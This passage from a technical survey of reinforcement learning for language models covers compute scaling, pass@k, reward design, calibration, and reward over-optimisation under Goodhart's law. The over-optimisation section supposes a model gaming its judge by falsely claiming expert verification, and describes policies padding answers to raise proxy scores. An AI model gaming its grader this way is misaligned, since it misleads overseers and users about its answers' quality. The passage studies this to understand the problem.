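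The number of prompts per batch affected the reward less than the number of attempts did. On easy problems, varying the number of prompts changed the reward by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for varying the number of attempts. On hard problems, the changes were 2.2% and 3.1%. The study recommends choosing the number of attempts to suit the compute budget, using the fewest prompts that keep training stable, and using the remaining compute for updates.

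Khatri and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts per prompt hardly affected the curve. However, they tried only 8 to 32 attempts, and they used fewer prompts as attempts increased to keep the batch the same size. Their result is compatible with that of *IsoCompute Playbook*, where the gains came largely from much bigger groups of attempts.

Large developers don't necessarily use big groups. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training on a wide mix of programming, office, visual and cybersecurity tasks, in batches of 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 rollouts per update. Cheng and colleagues do suggest adding prompts when a developer can't go through the same problems many times, but their experiments used mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, so their numbers may not transfer to agents.

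### Model size and grading

Counting rollouts leaves out the size of the policy and the computation the grader needs. Wilhelm and Kao count arithmetic operations, separating those used to generate rollouts, update the policy and calculate rewards. A policy with 7 billion parameters needs nearly five times as much computation per token as one with 1.5 billion, so the same total computation allows far fewer rollouts and updates.

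With rule-based rewards, a 3-billion-parameter policy earned the most reward when about 72% of the compute budget went to updates. With a process reward model, the best share was about 44%. The process reward model was more than twice the size of the policy and its compute came out of the same budget, so the lower share doesn't mean that the policy needed less learning.

The best division also depended on the measure of success. The setting with the most updates usually gave the highest accuracy on final answers, while an intermediate setting scored highest with a judge of reasoning quality. The differences were small, and with the process reward model the judge's scores for the two settings were only 0.015 apart. All these runs made only two attempts per prompt. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, both attempts get the same reward at least half the time on average, so the percentages are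 a poor guide for runs with more attempts per prompt.

Grading takes a noticeable share of the budget in large runs too. For the larger of Xiaomi's two models, it accounted for 12.7% of the cost, compared with 43.8% for generating rollouts and 43.5% for updates. *Thomson* (2026), a report on another family of language models, counts grading hardware separately. In each stage of reinforcement learning, 32 extra processors ran throughout so that model judges could score the outputs.

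### Average scores and Elo ratings

All the curves so far predict an average reward, usually a success rate. Averages are harder to predict in video games, where one discovery can suddenly bring many more points. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) compared the average with an Elo rating.

The team, from Google DeepMind, trained agents on Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically. Both are single-player games, so the researchers created contests by running every agent on the same 1,024 levels, which they had kept for testing. On each level, the agent with the higher score won, and equal scores gave each agent half a win. The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results, as a developer does when fitting a reward model to human comparisons. They set the rating of a randomly acting agent to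 zero.

The rating does not depend on the margin of victory. Suppose one agent scores 10, 12 and 500 on three levels, and another scores 11, 13 and 20. The first agent's average is 174 and the second's is about 15, but the second wins two of the three contests, so its rating is about 120 points higher.

The researchers fitted straight lines against the logarithm of compute, using runs with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and tested the predictions at 10¹⁸. In Starpilot, a line through the average scores fitted the small runs well but predicted the larger one poorly. In Craftax, it didn't fit the small runs either. Lines fitted to Elo ratings did much better, and their predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points in both games.

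According to these lines, ten times as much compute adds 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so an agent with the larger budget should beat one with the smaller budget on about four levels out of five. But at 10¹⁹ operations, both predictions were about 80 points too high, equivalent to an error of 11 percentage points in the win rate. The Craftax agents sized using the scaling law gained only 123 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹, a little over half the predicted 224. The shortfall may be noise, or progress may already have been slowing.

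Using Elo didn't remove every irregularity in Craftax either. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at three times that budget, and won again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because agents first learn to fight enemies and later learn to enter a dungeon, which brings more reward. While they learn the second skill, they stop using the first and don't need a larger network, so the smaller one benefits from getting more practice for the same compute. The researchers conclude that a single scaling law probably doesn't hold for every environment.

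The choice of scale can make the same progress look steady or uneven, as the sigmoid formula shows. In the table above, with B at 1, the policy has made 80% of its possible gain at 8,000 GPU-hours and 94% at 32,000, which looks like a slowdown. But the odds, meaning the ratio of the gain achieved to the gain remaining, rise from 4 to 16. Each fourfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by four, so the run is a straight line when odds and compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

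A sudden jump or a plateau in a chart of reward may therefore reflect the scale more than how the policy is learning. But a scale that gives a straight line isn't necessarily the right one. A developer who wants to know how many customer requests an agent will complete needs the success rate, even if it is harder to predict. An Elo rating only compares agents with one another, and it can keep rising while the newest agent wins by margins too small to notice. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an Elo rating is less informative when the size of the reward is itself meaningful.

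### What developers spend

Reinforcement learning used to take a small fraction of the compute used for pre-training, such as 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues report that xAI's increase in reinforcement learning compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 in 2025 was similar to OpenAI's from o1 to o3.

In February 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model as before, and that post-training had now used more compute than the model's pre-training. This comparison counts all of post-training, not only reinforcement learning, and post-training can exceed pre-training more easily when the base model took little compute to pre-train.

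Xiaomi reported in October 2026 that it had spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash model. As spending increased, the Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the Flash model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

These figures are hard to compare because a share of operations differs from a share of cost if one kind of work leaves processors idle more often. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that the same spending can therefore buy different amounts of computation in experiments and in final training runs. Reinforcement learning can also leave processors idle, for example while they wait for the slowest rollouts in a batch to finish.

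The best way to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning is also uncertain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different divisions of a given compute budget in very small models. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Khatri and colleagues used a model 400 times larger, so the direction of this result is more useful than the percentages. It suggests that reinforcement learning becomes a better use of compute once the base model is good enough.

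Evidence from larger models also suggests that the two stages complement each other. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says that for Cursor's next model, lower prediction error before reinforcement learning led to better performance after it. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, claimed in January 2026 that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress had therefore come from post-training. If this outside account is right, a developer can make substantial progress with an old base model, although SemiAnalysis also expected OpenAI to benefit from improving its pre-training again.

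### How much a long rollout teaches

Some argue that this spending will bring poor returns as tasks get longer. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when the policy passes half the time. At a 1% success rate, it carries an average of 0.08 bits. Xiaomi's rollouts have roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, so a plain pass or fail would give the trainer at most one bit for all that text. In pre-training, every token gives feedback, and a token to which the model assigned a one-in-four probability carries two bits. Doubling the length of a task halves the information per token from a final result, while in pre-training it stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* raises this kind of concern and contrasts it with the earlier era, when OpenAI scaled up pre-training by a factor of a million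 between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

The arithmetic is correct, but some bits are more useful than others. Most of what a model learns from a web page is irrelevant to repairing software, while a test result is directly relevant. The policy also generates its own rollouts, so the feedback is about mistakes it actually makes.

Developers can also get more than one bit from a rollout. Xiaomi compares the attempts within a group, so two programs that both pass the tests can still earn different rewards. A complete ranking of 16 attempts can carry up to 44 bits, compared with at most 16 for pass-or-fail results. Finer grading helps, but 44 bits is still very little for attempts that contain roughly two million tokens, and the extra judgments may be wrong.

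Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises and disputes a related estimate that the philosopher Toby Ord made from OpenAI's published charts. On the AIME competition, o1's score rose from around 20% to around 80% when it used about 100 times as much compute to answer, but only from around 33% to around 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore raised the score by roughly half as much as a tenfold increase in answering compute. At that rate, matching the full gain from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much training compute, or about 4,000 times without rounding the ratio to a half. Ord found roughly the same pattern in later OpenAI models.

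Epoch AI replies that Ord's calculation relies on a few points from charts without numbers on the compute axis, and that better methods change the slope. In a comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would cut the factor from 10,000 to 100. But Khatri and colleagues' experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show that the slope can change, though not what it is for today's largest models.

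Epoch AI accepts another part of Ord's argument, that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users pay for every time. It adds that training also enables models to do some tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of extra thinking. The cost of a given level of performance has been falling, by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

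## How the choice of reward shapes abilities

When measured reward rises during training, the model may have learned something new, or it may only do more often what the base model could already do occasionally. Researchers have debated since early 2025 which of these explains the gains from reinforcement learning, and the answer depends partly on which reward is used.

### Eliciting, making reliable, creating

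Training elicits an ability when the base model already has it but doesn't show it under the test conditions. In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) started from a model that did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles. It kept putting its answers in a box, although the instructions specified tags. After training, it solved these puzzles with high accuracy. A more lenient checker would presumably have revealed much of that ability without training.

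Training makes an ability reliable when the base model succeeds occasionally and the trained model succeeds most of the time. To check for this, a researcher has the base model try the same problem many times and sees whether it ever succeeds.

Training creates an ability when the trained model succeeds where the base model keeps failing, so whether an ability counts as created depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. If a model fails a problem 128 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). After 16,384 failures, the limit is about 0.02%.

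### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. It scores 10% with one attempt per problem (k = 1) and 99.997% with 100 attempts (k = 100). A trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 60% however many attempts it gets. The base model overtakes it at the ninth attempt, when its score reaches 61%. The trained model is therefore better for someone who wants one answer, while the base model is better for someone who has a reliable verifier and the budget for 100 attempts.

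### The argument that training only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found curves that cross in this way for mathematics, code and visual problems, and based an argument on them.

One way to measure a model's abilities is to count a problem as within its reach if the model solves it at least once in a large but practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to anyone who can't recognise the success.

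Yue and colleagues' best-supported claim is that, by this standard, base models can solve more problems than their trained versions. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Another trained model began nearly 30% ahead of its base model but fell behind as k grew. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

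A model that guesses often enough will sometimes hit the right number, so the researchers checked whether the base model's successes after many attempts were real solutions. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME competition, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses are less of a concern for code, because passing every test by chance is nearly impossible.

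The last premise is that the trained model's solutions were already among those the base model tends to write. The evidence for this is weaker. On AIME, the problems that the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model solved. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to each token of a text, so a perplexity of 1.25 corresponds to a probability of 0.8 per token. The base model gave the trained model's answers low perplexity, as it does its own most likely answers. But this test used only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely write. One token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would raise the perplexity of a 2,000-token solution by only about 0.6%.

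Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes a model more efficient at finding its existing solutions, but adds no fundamentally new ones and loses some of the old. Their measure can detect new abilities, since a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed clearly above its base model across the whole curve. The choice of algorithm does not seem to matter much. With each of the six they tried, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

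Loss of variety explains part of the decline. When the trained model sampled as randomly as the base model, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Much longer training, or tasks with many rounds of interaction, might change the result.

### Longer training

NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) tested whether longer training would help. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a much wider range of tasks than mathematics alone, and reported that it learned to solve puzzles on which the base model did poorly. *Scaling Up RL* describes a run of this kind that used about 136,000 tasks in five areas and took roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. To keep the policy from settling too early on a few kinds of answer, the team sampled at a high temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more frequent) and used a weak KL penalty. They could also replace the reference model with a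 recent copy of the policy whenever progress stalled or scores fell.

How each team handled the KL penalty may matter. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 hardly changed pass@1 but lowered pass@128 a lot. NVIDIA's coefficient was a tenth of that, and the resets let the policy keep moving away from its starting point.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also contributed to NVIDIA's report, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring task, the base model got 12% of questions right in one attempt and the trained model got 96%. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training had made an existing ability reliable. On a leg-counting task, the trained model got 28% right in one attempt and the base model got 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model reached only 30% and the base model reached 40%.

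On three other tasks, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts shown. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model solved at least once. Chance affects these counts, because a model that averages about one success in the full budget of attempts will often get none. But if the two models were equally able, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain almost four losses for every gain. By this measure, prolonged training created some abilities and made others harder to find.

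The same study compared imitation with reinforcement learning, using the same base model and the same set of mathematics problems. On Minerva, the policy trained by reinforcement learning scored higher with a single attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%), but the policy trained by imitation scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% versus 55.2%).

### Rewarding a set of attempts

Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately, so the policy gains nothing from trying different approaches. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, instead reward a set of k attempts if any one of them is correct. To avoid generating many separate sets, they work out the average over every possible set of k from the same N rollouts:

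average reward = 1 − (sets of k failures) / (all sets of k)

Suppose a model produces 16 rollouts for a problem, and each possible set of four earns a reward of 1 if it contains a correct rollout and 0 otherwise. If one rollout is correct, 1,365 of the 1,820 sets contain only failures, and the average reward is 0.25. If eight are correct, 70 sets contain only failures, and the average is 0.96. If 13 are correct, every set contains a correct rollout and earns the same reward, so the problem stops affecting the policy.

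The normalised advantage of a correct answer is then 1.73 when it is the only success and 0.20 when it is one of eight, compared with 3.87 and 1 under ordinary GRPO. A rare success therefore gets almost nine times the weight of a common one, up from about four times. In the earlier example, a developer who rewarded pass@100 would give the base model almost the maximum reward, so training would not push it towards becoming the model that always fails on 40% of the problems.

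Chen and colleagues report that this reward raised pass@k steadily without lowering pass@1. After further training, a model with 7 billion parameters outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on a set of puzzles. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), however, cites two studies in which pass@1 fell under such training. Its method keeps the ordinary reward but gives more weight to rare correct rollouts. Since most users see only one answer, a developer who rewards variety has to check that pass@1 doesn't fall.

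### Skills the base model lacks

If a model never solves a task, an all-or-nothing reward has no successes to reinforce, but partial credit can give training a starting point. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen any solutions in pre-training.

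One family of these puzzles had 742 for training and 100 for testing. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none in 128 attempts per puzzle. Training with a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test, and 0 otherwise, did not improve the model. When the researchers instead rewarded the fraction of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped improving, and almost none of its programs passed every test.

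They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, starting from this partly trained model. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed, and then the rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Partial credit had made success just common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work. Each step involved 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of one in 1,000 would have produced at least one success in about half of the steps.

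This is the clearest case of a reward creating an ability, as the failed runs used the same model, problems and algorithm. But creating an ability this way requires a task where partial credit leads towards the full solution. NVIDIA's ProRL run also gave partial credit for code and puzzles but not for mathematics, which may be one reason 39 of its 48 newly solved questions were outside mathematics.

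Another option is to show the model a few solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find problems at the edge of its ability. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems, half of which the original model had rarely solved and half of which it had never solved. The original model imitated these solutions and then trained with ordinary rewards, and the researchers repeated the cycle until they had completed it three times. Across five models, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks ended 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. The method used strikingly few written solutions, but because the models also learned by imitating them, the gain cannot be credited to the reward alone.

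Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, training amplifies them. If it has mastered only the component skills, the obstacle is combining them. If it lacks those skills, it needs to learn them first, usually from examples.

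Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so applying them in turn changes 12345 to 23451 and then to 53451. The problems required two to four operations, including both kinds. Qu prepared versions of three small models with different amounts of practice and gave each the same 150 updates of GRPO. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

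| Practice before reinforcement learning | Pass@1 before → after | Pass@64 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, never combined | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.180 → 0.482 |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.893 → 1.000 |

The model in the second row performed each operation perfectly but learned nothing about combining them. After 100 examples that combined operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 almost as much as pass@1, so the model began to solve problems it had almost never solved before. After 300 such examples, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable.

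*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning builds new combined skills only if the base model has enough of the components. Qu's second row shows that having the components isn't sufficient. One of the other models, Gemma-3-1B, did learn to combine the operations without any combined examples, and its pass@1 rose from 0 to 0.476. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once before training began, though none of the test problems, and these few chance successes were apparently enough for it to learn.

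Qu's tasks are artificial and the models are tiny, but Cheng and colleagues found a similar division in larger models on mathematics. Increasing the number of attempts per prompt improved the model's worst attempts on easy problems, making it more reliable, and its best attempts on hard problems, so that it solved more of them. Yue's and Sun's findings can therefore both be right, since they studied models with different starting points and different rewards.

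### When random rewards raise scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., first published in 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Rewarding the model for matching an answer known to be wrong raised its score by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models did not benefit in this way.

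Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect of random rewards to clipping. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out, because each rollout is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, whatever it contains. Clipping breaks this symmetry. If the limits are 1.2 and 0.8 times the old probability, a token with an old probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. The upper limit therefore never stops an increase, while the lower limit stops decreases at 0.72. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become even more likely.

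Strengthening a model's existing habits helps only if those habits are useful. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code in its reasoning, even though it can't run the code, and it tends to be more accurate when it does. Shao and colleagues found that the share of its answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% with training, even when the rewards were spurious.

Another explanation is that the model had memorised the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random rewards, inverted rewards given only for wrong solutions, and rewards for matching a popular wrong answer. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for the layers that switch the network from reasoning to recall. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before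 training and right afterwards, so it may count ordinary improvement as memorisation.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends an explanation in which clipping makes the policy's choices less varied. The researchers add that reduced variety is no replacement for a real reward and can leave the policy stuck on poor solutions. They believe that contamination did not affect their training data, because none of their training datasets appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't resolve the concern about MATH-500, which is that the model had seen the test problems.

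These explanations can all be partly true, and in each of them the random reward brings out something the model learned in pre-training. This is a problem for research on reward design, much of which has used Qwen models and older mathematics tests. A new reward that adds 22 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 has done about as well as a random reward. To show that the reward itself matters, researchers need to compare it with a random reward, and to use other model families and problems written after the model was trained.

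### Guessing and admitting ignorance

How a grader scores "I don't know" also affects what a model learns to do. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer scores −0.5 instead, a guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5, or −0.2, so "I don't know" is better. With that penalty, guessing is better only when the policy has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

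GRPO trains this difference into the model's behavior. In a group of four rollouts, one might be right, two wrong and one an admission of ignorance. Under right-or-wrong grading, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the admission gets the same negative advantage as the errors. With the penalty, the rewards are 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. They average zero, so training discourages the errors but has no direct effect on the admission. If all three answers were wrong, right-or-wrong grading would provide no training signal, while the penalty would make admitting ignorance more likely.

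Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Some errors arise in pre-training, but nearly all the popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers competing on them favour models that guess. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. A model that should answer only when its confidence exceeds t should lose t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%.

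In its announcement of that paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. By accuracy alone, the older model is slightly better. With a penalty of 0.5 per error, the newer model ranks higher, scoring 0.09 against about −0.14. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish why the newer one declined more often.

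A fixed penalty has a drawback in training. Early on, a policy that solves 5% of hard problems would do best by declining all of them, and a policy that always declines never discovers how to solve any. Calibration rewards avoid this by asking for an answer every time, along with a stated probability that it is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. One such reward is

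reward = correctness − (stated probability − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. With a true chance of 20%, claiming certainty earns −0.6 on average, claiming 0% earns 0, and stating 20% earns 0.04. An honest statement always earns the most, and it earns the square of the true chance, so the policy also gains by finding better answers.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this reward. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, ordinary right-or-wrong training gave an accuracy of about 63%. The model's stated confidence missed its actual accuracy by an average of 0.37, roughly the gap it would have if it claimed certainty every time. With the calibration reward, accuracy was about 62% and the gap was 0.03. The calibration reward also improved calibration on other kinds of questions,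 while ordinary training made it worse. The method needs a verifier, though, so it can't directly teach a model how sure to be about an essay or strategic advice.

### Beyond answers that can be checked

Most of the well-documented gains from reinforcement learning are in subjects where a program can check the work. The model in *Scaling Up RL* improved by an average of 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science questions, 18.1 in following instructions and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Part of the gain in puzzles came from learning the answer format. The model often made no meaningful progress in some harder categories of puzzle, which the researchers attributed to missing skills or background knowledge. Because it had trained on tasks from all five areas, these figures are little evidence of whether training in one area improves performance in another.

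Abilities may also seem to grow mainly in such subjects because growth is easy to measure there. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weak performance on general requests suggests that training on checkable problems alone isn't enough to handle them well. The evidence on rubric rewards is also inconclusive, because judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers in the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues. It is still hard to tell how much a model's abilities grow when the only available reward is an opinion.

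In checkable subjects, researchers can measure transfer by changing the problems in controlled ways. Sun and colleagues had models write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon. Trained models did well on harder versions of familiar problems, such as a smaller container with more frequent collisions. They could also combine skills learned separately, for instance when both the container and the object rotated, although performance dropped as the problems became more complex. They did worst when a problem required a different approach, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the ball repeat the same path forever.

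A single score can hide such differences. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked which combinations of arithmetic steps a model learned in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They distinguish learning to combine known skills in new ways from merely handling longer problems, two things researchers often confuse. Pass@k doesn't separate them because it measures only whether the model reached the target.

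## Over-optimising a proxy reward

Over-optimisation is training a policy past the point where further gains in proxy reward worsen its performance on the intended objective. When DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness, for example, the reward kept rising while performance in programming contests fell. In lecture slides on learning from human feedback, Lambert explains that the training reward usually keeps climbing and the run seems healthy, but scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

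A falling score can have causes other than over-optimisation, such as noise or overfitting. If a model solves 70% of 500 test problems, the standard error is about 2 points, so a one-point drop between two checkpoints may be noise. An overfitted policy does well on its training prompts and worse on new ones, even with the same grader, whereas an over-optimised policy gets high marks on new prompts too, but those marks no longer track quality. Lambert therefore calls over-optimisation a problem of measurement rather than generalisation.

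Over-optimisation can happen without any training, when a developer samples many answers from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. It therefore doesn't require deliberate cheating by the policy, since the model in this case has learned nothing about the grader.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

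The mildest is regressional. Every imperfect score contains some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. Then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality and the error in the score have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. Higher scores still indicate better answers, but the difference in quality is smaller than the difference in score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

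In the extremal variant, optimising the score selects answers unlike those for which it was accurate. For example, if labelers compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one, a reward model may give its highest scores to 2,000-word answers, which are longer than readers want.

Causal Goodhart can occur even in answers of ordinary length. For example, padding an answer makes it longer, as thorough answers usually are, without making it more thorough.

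The adversarial variant requires another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A language model would do something similar if it worked out what its judge looks for and added a claim that experts had verified the answer.

### An experiment with a model as the true judge

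Finding the point at which quality starts to fall requires measuring it throughout optimisation, and human judgements are too expensive to collect that often. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

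They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The chosen answers differ from the policy's usual ones by a KL divergence of

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The researchers wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

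best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how much the proxy's flaws lower it later. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives these results.

| Samples (n) | KL in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
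| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2, which takes about 148 samples, and returns to zero at d = 4. Going from 148 samples to 60,000 takes 400 times as much work and loses a third of the improvement, while the proxy score keeps rising. The coefficients are invented, but the range of sample counts is realistic. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully at up to 60,000.

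The formula for reinforcement learning declines more gently. The gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the d of the peak, not at twice that d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats and the gain is gone at about 55. (The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further for the same improvement, so 10 nats of reinforcement learning and 10 nats of best-of-n sampling are very different amounts of optimisation. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning had the higher peak gold score.

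Larger proxies were more robust to over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use one value of α for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but repeating the same comparisons four times had no effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, yet the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This suggests that larger policies don't over-optimise sooner, but the evidence is limited because only two policy sizes were tested.

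Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart, which comes from simple random error, would reduce the gain but not reverse it. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Performance still peaks and then declines without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The reinforcement learning formula again fitted the results when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

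### How much optimisation the data can support

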